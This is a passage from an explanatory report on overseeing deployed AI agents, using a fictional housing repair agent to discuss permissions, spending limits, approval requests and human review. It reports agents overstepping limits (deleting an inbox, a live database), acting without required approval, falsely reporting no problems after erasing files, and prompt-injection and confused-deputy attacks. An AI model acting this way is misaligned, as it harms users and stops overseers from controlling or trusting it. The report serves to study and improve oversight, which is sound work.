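Documented cases in which workers or residents changed how an organisation uses an AI agent are hard to find. The trade union guide *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT*, from Union Syndicale, describes a worker who used log data to show that a data-entry error had triggered an automated dismissal, and got it reversed. The guide cites a 2024 report about a Spanish court and an AI-generated dismissal letter, but gives few details. The case shows that access to logs can help one person overturn one decision, but not that the employer changed its system.

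The clearest example of people changing a plan comes from outside AI. Arnstein describes a federal programme in Denver whose planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that these stores also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. Consultation, the fourth of Arnstein's eight rungs, was enough here because the residents knew something the planners did not and the planners were willing to listen.

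### Unpaid work and decisions already made

Taking part takes time, and the people an agent affects most may have little to spare. Arnstein quotes a woman complaining that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day". Residents in some neighbourhoods demanded a fee for interviews. Workers can face a worse problem, because if the schedulers spend months correcting the agent's bookings and explaining their own judgement, they may be training their replacement.

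Deployers can meet much of this objection with money and guarantees. The housing company could pay tenants for meetings and count the schedulers' contributions as working time. It could also promise beforehand that nobody will lose their job because of what they teach the agent, since it is unlikely to get honest answers otherwise.

Money doesn't help if the managers have already made up their minds. In New Haven, officials invited residents to a meeting about a grant proposal the residents had not helped write, then held a vote on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. A landlord could similarly ask tenants whether they want faster repairs, and later cite their answer as support for the agent.

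Arnstein responds to such meetings by demanding more power for the participants. A company that is not ready to give up any power should still be honest about it, by saying before a meeting which choices are open and publishing afterwards what it changed and why it rejected the other suggestions. If no choices are open, it should send out a notice and not call it a consultation. Tenants will also need their own technical adviser, since Arnstein found that residents' influence depended on expert help and on how well they had organised.

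Even a well-run committee may not represent everyone. The tenant's 84-year-old mother is unlikely to stand for election to it, so her right to challenge a booking should not depend on the committee. The company should also phone some tenants who never complain or come to meetings.

### What tenants and schedulers could decide

An elected tenants' committee could decide how long the agent must wait for a reply, and how many ways it must try to reach someone, before closing anything other than a heating complaint. It could also rank non-urgent repairs, decide whether rent arrears should affect a tenant's place in the queue, and set the criteria for giving a home priority for heating.

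The schedulers know which jobs go wrong. They could decide which calls should always go to a person, such as those from tenants who are distressed or hard to understand, and which routine bookings they would be glad to hand over to the agent. The company should also need their agreement before it uses the agent's logs to judge their performance.

Managers would remain responsible for the budget, legal duties, security rules and emergency response. Tenants and schedulers will sometimes disagree. Tenants may want a person to answer the phone until ten at night, and the schedulers may not want to work that late. The managers would then have to decide, explain their decision to both groups, and perhaps pay for an evening shift.

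## Setting what an agent may do without asking

A tenants' committee may decide that the hypothetical repair agent must wait three days before closing a complaint about a dripping tap, but the rule has no effect until someone builds it into the software. The same is true of the managers' spending rules and the schedulers' list of calls that a person must take. Most of this work happens before the agent runs, when the deployer decides what the agent can access, how much it can spend and what it must leave alone.

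### Identity, access and ceilings

An agent needs its own identity. If the repair agent logs in with the property manager's password, it can do everything she can do, and the log will show its mistakes under her name. IMDA recommends that every agent have a verifiable identity tied to a person or department. The log should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend a central register of agents. Systems should refuse any agent that is not on it, including old agents that everyone has forgotten.

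Permissions then attach to that identity. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs. The agencies cite everyday violations, such as a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. An agent can also be misused when it already has more access than the person instructing it, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. In the agencies' example, a company's agent for installing security updates can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. The system should have checked the insider's permissions as well as the agent's.

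An agent's access should also expire. Agents identify themselves to other systems with digital keys, and anyone who steals a permanent key can use it until somebody notices. The agencies advise issuing keys that expire when the job is complete, and new ones for high-impact actions. The repair agent could gain access to a flat's record when the tenant reports a fault and lose it when the repair is finished.

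A deployer can list the tools an agent may use, the ones it may not, or both. Listing the allowed tools is usually safer, because a tool the deployer overlooks is then blocked rather than permitted.

Spending limits are easy to get wrong. The repair agent's £200 limit applies to each booking, so if it books 250 visits in a day, it could commit the housing company to £50,000 without asking anyone. It could also avoid the limit by splitting a £380 job into two £190 bookings. The company needs one limit for each repair and another for each day.

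Finally, a deployer can separate roles so that no agent can complete a harmful action alone. One agent might read incoming emails but be unable to book or pay, while another books visits and never sees the emails. The thief who sent the company false bank details would then have reached only an agent that cannot change bank details. This protection weakens if the first agent can send free text to the second, because the text may contain a malicious instruction. IMDA recommends structured messages, which for a repair could be a form with fields for the flat, the fault and its urgency.

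### Why written instructions are not enough

The deployer could instead write all these limits into the agent's instructions, but instructions may guide the model without guaranteeing what it does. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" requests for this reason. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

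*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how much difference enforcing tool limits in software makes. Uppala assembled 507 tools for services such as payments and messaging, and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. Each model tried the tasks with no guidance, with instructions that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and with software that hid the forbidden tools from the model.

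| Model | Chose a forbidden tool with no guidance | With written instructions | With software enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model cannot pick a tool it is not shown, and if it names one anyway, a second check blocks the call. The other figures are a poor guide to current agents, because the models were small or old and Uppala forced them to choose a tool every time. A newer model may well break its instructions much less often. But a fraudster can keep trying, so even a 1% failure rate is too high for an action like changing bank details.

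Instructions are still worth writing because, according to *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a product's instructions and surrounding software can together cut an agent's measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This makes a bad action rarer, but a permission check can rule it out. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), software outside the model checked which files the agent had authority over, and the agent never removed any other file in 1,350 trials. The trials tested only that the checks work as built, so they don't show how the checks would fare against a determined attacker.

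Enforcement also depends on having the right facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that were given an organisation's rules but not the details needed to apply them. In 60 risky cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules 15 times and GPT-5.4 nano 51 times. Ordinary software would have the same problem, because it can hold the repair agent to approved contractors only if somebody keeps the list up to date.

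Software can easily enforce "spend no more than £200", but some rules, such as "be patient with a distressed tenant", can't be reduced to a fixed test. For harms that are hard to define in advance, IMDA accepts that a second AI model may be the best safeguard available, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

### Tencent's tiers and Terminal 3's credential

Engineers at Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, use an agent called CodeBuddy that can write, test and deploy code. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy's default permissions vary with the risk. It may read files without asking, but it needs approval to modify them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Approval for a shell command, which acts directly on the computer's operating system, can be permanent for a project or a particular command. Teams can loosen these defaults for a project such as an internal documentation site,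 and tighten them for one with access to passwords or live systems.

Permanent approval saves time, but a later version of a harmless command may include something extra, so CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation from a website, CodeBuddy can require new approval for a later version that also writes an unexpected file.

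Terminal 3, the data-privacy company with the payroll agent, limits the agent's authority to one payroll run at a time. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential specifying which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply, which expenses it may accept, and the most it may transfer in total. That limit is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that it doesn't allow.

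This is a good model for other deployers because the agent's authority comes from a particular person, covers a particular job and then expires. But it doesn't ensure that the payments are right. If the staff records still list somebody who left in March, the agent could pay them and stay under the ceiling. Both cases describe a design and give no figures for how often the controls fail.

### What agent products offer

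Wang and colleagues examined 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026, and sorted the ways of involving people into five categories. The table shows how many papers, products and plugins include each category.

| Category | What the person does | Papers | Products | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
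| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses actions as they come up | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules in advance | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing extra, because the system compares the agent's actions with the original request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues argue that none of the five approaches combines strong security with a low mental burden. Approving each action gives users a firm veto, but one programming task can trigger dozens of requests. Rules in everyday language are easy to write, but the agent can easily break them. Formal rules are reliable, but most users can't write them. Software that writes formal rules automatically does not yet solve this problem, since one such system missed nearly 30% of the rules it needed. Intent anchoring takes no effort from users, but they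 may not know why their agent suddenly refuses a request.

Scope configuration falls in the middle, and its weakness is that the agent's access tends to grow. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent can do more, and few products make it easy to take access away. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during development work. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems.

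They placed the categories on the two scales by judgement and did not measure how tired users became or how many attacks succeeded. The trade-off may also be less rigid than it looks. They cite Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%. RTBAS, an experimental system that asks people only about risky actions, stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted it.

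The zero for intent anchoring also needs a qualification. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that some used an AI model to approve actions automatically, which is at least closely related to intent anchoring. When they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking. In one case it created an email draft and said that their request had implied permission. Users of these products often had to choose between constant interruptions and an automatic reviewer they could neither see nor adjust.

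### An experiment with standing rules

Rules that people set for themselves in advance seem to avoid that choice. Yan tested them in August 2026 on 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through the same 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport and tidying an inbox. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven were "overreach", actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

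One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside those four categories ran automatically.

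| Outcome | Step-by-step approval | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the step-by-step group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through. Its rate was 14.5 points lower than the automatic review group's (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules cut the number of requests but did not reliably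 save time. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision to be made case by case. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping anything useful. They could not have known this when they set their rules, because they had not yet seen the day's actions.

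It is less clear why this group approved requests so often. People who chose "never" received no requests in that category, so those who did receive them were probably more permissive to begin with. This difference can't explain why a lower share of overreach was blocked, because that share includes automatic refusals. Yan also added 19 of the 35 people later without random assignment, but the gap with step-by-step approval was larger, at 25 points, among the participants originally assigned at random.

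Thirty of the 34 people in the step-by-step group let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, an overreach many travellers would appreciate. Participants also weren't risking their own money or messages. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that writing rules makes people careless, but it shows that an "ask" rule gives little protection by itself. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a deployer should not take that feeling as evidence of protection.

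Yan suggests more specific rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount. If a landlord tells an agent to "ask before spending money", the agent has to ask about every booking. The landlord could approve most bookings in advance with a rule such as "book approved contractors for up to £200 per repair".

### Who writes the rules, and for whom

Approaches based on security and on human control both favour giving an agent narrow access, because an attacker then has less to exploit and an overseer has less to understand. They differ on who should write the rules.

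None of the 13 academic proposals for specifying policies that Wang and colleagues reviewed expects ordinary users to write the rules. Some products do let users write them, but often in everyday language, and the agent may ignore them. Wang and colleagues conclude that users get the least reliable enforcement, which is slightly too strong because ordinary software enforces two of the four kinds of user-written rules they list. But those two, a list of blocked commands and a set of command-line options, mainly help programmers.

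Rules written by a product's maker may not suit the people who use it. Michael and Roesner give the example of an agent that is allowed to send passport details only to recognised airlines. One customer wants to use a small specialist travel agency, and another never wants to share passport details. Letting each user set the rule would satisfy both.

Letting individual users set the agent's rules would not work for a repair queue, because each tenant could tell the agent to put her first. Michael and Roesner similarly argue that customer-service agents need some rules that no single user can change, because they serve people with conflicting aims. *Subjects, Not Authors* proposes enforcing terms that the parties have already negotiated, whereas other systems rely on rules a developer wrote. The housing company could likewise enforce an agreement between its managers and the tenants' committee.

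Rules can permit an action that defeats their purpose, whoever writes them. The repair agent, for example, closed complaints from tenants whose heating was still off. Sometimes the deployer can remove the permission, as with an agent that installs updates and has no need to delete firewall logs. But the repair agent has to close complaints, so the company can only add conditions, and the agent might still evade them, for example by recording a heating fault as a plumbing job.

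### A permission table for the repair agent

Here is how the invented housing company might set its agent's permissions. Software enforces every row, and the agent's instructions explain the reasons.

| Action | Permission | Limit or condition | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a tenant's address, phone number and priority mark | Allow | Only while that tenant's repair is open; no rent or medical records | Managers, with the tenants' committee deciding who qualifies for priority |
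| Book an ordinary repair | Allow | Approved contractors; £200 per repair, however many visits it takes | Managers |
| Book an emergency heating repair | Allow | Approved contractors; £400 per repair | Managers, after consulting tenants |
| Book anything dearer | Ask | An overseer decides | Managers |
| Close a heating complaint | Allow only if the tenant confirms that the heating works | Otherwise a person decides | Managers and the tenants' committee |
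| Close any other complaint | Allow | After the waiting period and the agreed number of attempts to reach the tenant | Tenants' committee |
| Pay a contractor | Ask | A person checks the bill; payment goes only to the account on file | Managers |
| Refuse a repair | Never | The agent may recommend it to a person | Managers |
| Handle a call from a distressed tenant or a report of gas | Never | The agent passes it to a person at once | Schedulers for distressed callers, managers for gas |
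| Change bank details, its own permissions or the logs | Never | No exceptions | Security team |

IMDA recommends refusing by default any kind of action that no rule covers, and any action that needs approval when nobody is available to give it. This default is sensible for payments but could leave somebody without heating on a Sunday night. The company therefore needs someone on call who can authorise emergency repairs above £400.

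The agent also needs a daily spending ceiling. If it books 250 repairs a day at an average of £95, it spends £23,750, so the managers might set the ceiling at £30,000. During a cold snap, the agent could reach that limit by early afternoon. The software should then hold routine bookings until a manager decides whether to raise the ceiling, but let the agent keep booking heating engineers.

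## Designing approval requests that people can judge

Whenever the invented housing company's permission table leaves a decision to a person, the agent sends an approval request and waits. How well this protects a tenant depends on how many requests the overseer has already answered that day, what information the request gives her, and what she can do besides approving it.

### Which actions need a person

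IMDA suggests that organisations require approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data for good, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
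- actions that the user wants to check, such as purchases above an amount they choose

A deployer still has to interpret this list. A literal reading of "sending messages" would cover every text the repair agent sends, including "Your plumber will come on Monday". The company could instead require approval only for messages that close a complaint or refuse a repair. The third kind is easy to overlook because an unusual action, such as a fourth £90 visit to the same tap in a month, can be within every limit.

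People also disagree about which actions are risky. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper on programming agents, reviewers labelled 125 actions by hand and reached only moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One engineer's list of risky actions is therefore a poor basis for deciding what overseers see.

In a long task, the deployer also has to choose when the agent should ask, because an early mistake found only at the end may mean starting again. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared two schedules for checking an agent's work, using 48 participants who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. In one, people checked only at the end. In the other, they also checked at intermediate points, which a mathematical model chose to minimize the expected total time. The intermediate checks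 cut the average time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether well-timed checks catch more harmful actions.

### What the 93% approval rate measures

The 93% approval rate that people often cite for approval fatigue comes from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It lets an AI model approve or block the programming agent's actions in place of the user. The engineering post mentions that users accept 93% of manual permission prompts as a reason they might want this.

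Anthropic did not report how many users or prompts the figure covers, over what period, or how many of the accepted actions were harmful. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 95% of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The difference suggests that people look harder at a whole plan than at a single command, although they may also reject plans for reasons of taste unrelated to safety.

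Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

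This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising agents, but it probably exaggerates how careless people are at work. The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is large enough to take seriously.

Fewer requests do not always lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who answered 10 requests blocked no more overreach than people who answered all 18, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

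### How many requests to send

On the invented housing company's original winter day, the agent takes 1,200 actions, of which 120 are consequential. It gets 12 wrong, including nine of the consequential ones. Suppose the four overseers share the reviews equally and each review takes 90 seconds, rather than the five minutes assumed when the company was deciding what to delegate.

| | Ask about every action | Ask about consequential actions |
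|---|---|---|
| Requests per overseer | 300 | 30 |
| Review time per overseer | 7.5 hours | 45 minutes |
| Errors that reach an overseer | 12 | 9 |
| Share of those errors caught (assumed) | 30% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 3.6 | 7.2 |

With these assumed catch rates, the narrow gate catches twice as many errors as the broad one while asking about a tenth of the actions. Because it never shows overseers the three routine errors, they must catch a higher share of the rest for it to do better. If overseers catch a share *b* of the errors they see under the broad gate and *n* under the narrow one, the narrow gate catches more when 9*n* is greater than 12*b*, or when *n* is more than 4/3 of *b*. For example, if overseers catch 30% under the broad gate, the narrow gate catches more errors only if they catch more than 40% under it. If tiredness made no difference and both rates were the same, the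 broad gate would catch more.

This calculation gives a badly worded acknowledgement the same weight as a home without heating. If the company counts only consequential errors, and overseers reviewing everything are as likely to catch those as minor ones, the narrow gate catches more of them whenever its catch rate is even slightly higher than theirs.

The 80% is optimistic. If the overseers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 17% with few requests and 5% with many, the narrow gate would catch about 1.5 errors and the broad one 0.6. The narrow gate would still be better, but it would let through more than ten of the twelve errors. The company therefore has to use the time it saves by sending fewer requests to make each one better.

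It also needs some check on the 1,080 routine actions, since even an ordinary booking can leave a frail tenant without heating. An AI model could screen these actions and send the doubtful ones to an overseer, but it would miss some too. When Anthropic tested its automatic checker on 52 real cases of Claude going beyond what users had authorised, the checker let 17% through. Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

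### When approval tells the reviewer too little

Some people approve harmful actions because they can't recognise the harm from the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. In the worst cases, agents wiped whole drives or leaked passwords.

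Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes into failures of the model, the software around it and the user's review, and a report could have more than one cause. Failures in user review were a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the user had to judge an uninformative request; some reports involved both.

A typical uninformative request shows only the command to be run, such as "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, and the request does not show that code. A user could read the whole request carefully and still unknowingly approve the deletion of their files.

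Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative requests lead people to approve everything automatically. That is plausible, but the 80 reports mainly show that nobody was checking, and users may have turned the requests off for other reasons. Public reports also over-represent dramatic failures, so the counts don't measure how often agents damage files.

A plain-language explanation can help people judge a request. IMDA reports that when Tencent's programming agent proposes a complicated command to back up a database, it explains where it will save the copy and says that the original will not change. But the agent writes this explanation itself, so a developer who can't read the command has to trust the agent's description of it.

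### Showing what an action would complete

A request can describe the next action accurately but omit what makes that action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

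Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review requests like this one. Each person used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and made 12 decisions, six on harmful requests and six on legitimate ones. This produced 960 decisions in total, with 120 on harmful requests and 120 on legitimate ones for each interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
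|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a full log in time order as well | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence view quotes the user's rule and shows the exact action. It then connects the earlier steps to that action in a short statement: the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give the auditor that material. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement and has to decide for herself whether the action breaks the rule.

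Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were organised by consequence. After statistical adjustment, the second reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Organising the evidence may well help, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

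The study also did not rule out that the consequence view leads reviewers to block more legitimate requests. They approved two fewer with it than with the log, an adjusted difference of 1.7 points, and the plausible range runs from a fall of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface, perhaps because a short statement cannot explain that many steps.

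Half the requests were harmful, a much larger share than most overseers would see, and people who expect trouble may refuse more. Twelve decisions are also too few to test fatigue. If the housing company's overseers wrongly refused 14% of sound actions, as the volunteers did with the consequence view, they would hold up about 16 sound actions a day under the narrow gate and 168 under the broad one. The company should count those refusals too, since some would delay a repair.

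### Facts the agent did not write

An overseer needs information that doesn't come from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood something will usually repeat the misunderstanding in its summary, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the repair agent has read "no heating since Friday" as a routine fault, it will ask the overseer to approve a routine visit, and the summary will make sense.

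The file-damage reports show how unreliable an agent's account can be. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

Anthropic applies the same principle to its automatic checker. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the checker to a bad decision. Anthropic also removes tool results, mainly because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the checker did worse on a test of overeager actions. The test was of an AI model, but persuasive explanations can mislead people too.

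In Hossain and colleagues' design, software separate from the agent records what the agent actually does and which files the agent used to make each new file. The consequence statement comes from this record, which can have gaps. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps when its record was complete, and 63.8% when parts were missing. A confident statement based on an incomplete record could mislead the reviewer, so Hossain and colleagues want the interface to show what is missing. They have not yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

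For the repair agent, independent information would include the tenant's own words, the engineer's visit record and the date a contractor's bank details last changed. If the payment system had shown "account changed on Tuesday", the overseer who unknowingly paid a thief would have had a reason to phone the plumber.

The approval must also apply to the exact action she saw. If she approves a £350 boiler repair and the price rises to £450 before the agent books it, the software should cancel the approval and ask again.

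### Making people think before they answer

An overseer can have all the right facts and still accept the agent's proposal without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, such as having people record their own view before they see the agent's, or asking them what assumption their approval rests on. They do not test these proposals.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested some of these ideas on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

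When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people who faced one of these obstacles followed the suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately. They also found the right ingredient more often (27% against 8%). But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm done by a wrong suggestion. Across all the meals, the obstacles made no measurable difference to accuracy, and people found the system more complex with them.

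IMDA suggests including a confidence score in approval requests, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on one. People who were told when the AI was unsure did not do measurably better than people who saw only its explanation.

Friction doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three friction measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

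The evidence on reasoning questions is more confusing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

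People who were asked questions about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who were asked "what if" questions. But they did not do significantly better than people who were asked nothing, and they were less accurate than that group in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Answering both sets of questions did not improve accuracy, although people rated the combination as more helpful than either set alone. The questions did not measurably change overall workload. A deployer should therefore test a question on its own overseers before adding it to every request, and should not judge the question by whether they like it.

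Recording a view first suits some of the repair agent's requests better than others. When the agent recommends refusing a repair, the overseer could read the tenant's message, look at the photographs and choose "repair" or "refuse" before seeing the recommendation. This may also help her keep her skill at judging repairs. Recording a view first would be pointless for a contractor's bill, since she cannot guess the amount. The time this adds also depends on the number of requests. An extra 30 seconds on each one would take 15 minutes of an overseer's day under the narrow gate, but two and a half hours under the broad one.

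Batch review reduces interruptions by letting the agent finish a unit of work before showing all its proposed changes together. This could reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as one block of flats always getting the latest appointments. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or rejects them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than existing arrangements and matched their 99% success rate. These tests do not show how carefully people read a long list of changes at the end of a workday.

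Batching approval requests works only when the requests can wait. The housing company could group Friday's contractor payments, with any changes of bank account listed first, but it could not hold heating complaints until the evening.

### Possible answers and silence

Overseers often need more options than yes or no. IMDA suggests that approving or refusing is enough for a request such as database access, while editing may work better for a complicated plan. For example, an overseer who thinks the agent has chosen the wrong plumber should be able to change the plumber without rejecting the repair.

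For high-risk actions, IMDA also suggests asking overseers for a written reason before they approve or reject. If they had to explain only refusals, busy overseers would have an incentive to approve. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive, though tired overseers may start pasting in the same sentence each time.

The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers. IMDA generally advises blocking the action. Anthropic's auto mode does something similar. After the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If the agent is running where nobody can respond, the program ends. Zhong and colleagues' file system leaves the changes pending.

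None of these defaults suits a heating emergency. For urgent requests, the software should alert a second overseer after a few minutes and then take whichever permitted action is least likely to hurt the tenant.

### A request from the repair agent

Suppose a tenant of the fictional housing company reports at 8:10 on a January morning that her radiators are cold. The agent texts her instructions for resetting the boiler, gets no reply for an hour and proposes to close the complaint. A poor request would read "Reset instructions sent, no further contact. Close complaint?" This is accurate, but it makes closing the complaint sound reasonable. A better request would contain the following.

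| Part of the request | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| The managers' rule | Close a heating complaint only when the heating works |
| The exact action | Close the complaint and cancel Thursday's provisional visit |
| Facts from company records | The tenant's own message; one text sent at 8:15; no phone call; the home has a priority mark for heating |
| The consequence | No engineer will visit, and nobody has confirmed that the heating works |
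| What is missing | Whether the tenant has read the text |
| Possible answers | Send an engineer today; phone the tenant first; close the complaint and give a reason |
| If nobody answers within 30 minutes | The complaint stays open and the agent books an emergency heating engineer for up to £400 |

Here only closing the complaint requires a reason, so keeping it open is slightly easier. The company can justify this because an unnecessary visit costs it some money, whereas closing the complaint wrongly could leave someone in a cold home overnight. A request to pay a contractor should instead make it easier to hold the payment, because the company may never recover the money.

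## Supervising, stopping and undoing an agent's work

Under the narrower approval rule, the invented housing company's agent takes 1,080 of its 1,200 daily actions without asking anyone. People can still supervise those actions by setting limits beforehand, watching the agent work or checking the results. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 software developers how they supervise programming agents.

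The interviews took about an hour each, in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and let them explain what oversight meant to them. They described four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. These categories partly reflect the order of the questions. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and agents have improved a lot since 2025. The interviews are a better guide to people's habits than to how often agents fail.

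### Before the agent starts

People control an agent in advance through its settings, permissions and standing instructions. One developer kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. A third worked with an agent that another team had set up and didn't know who had chosen its model. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, partly because they mostly wrote new requests for each task and neglected the standing instructions, which more experienced users considered the main influence on quality.

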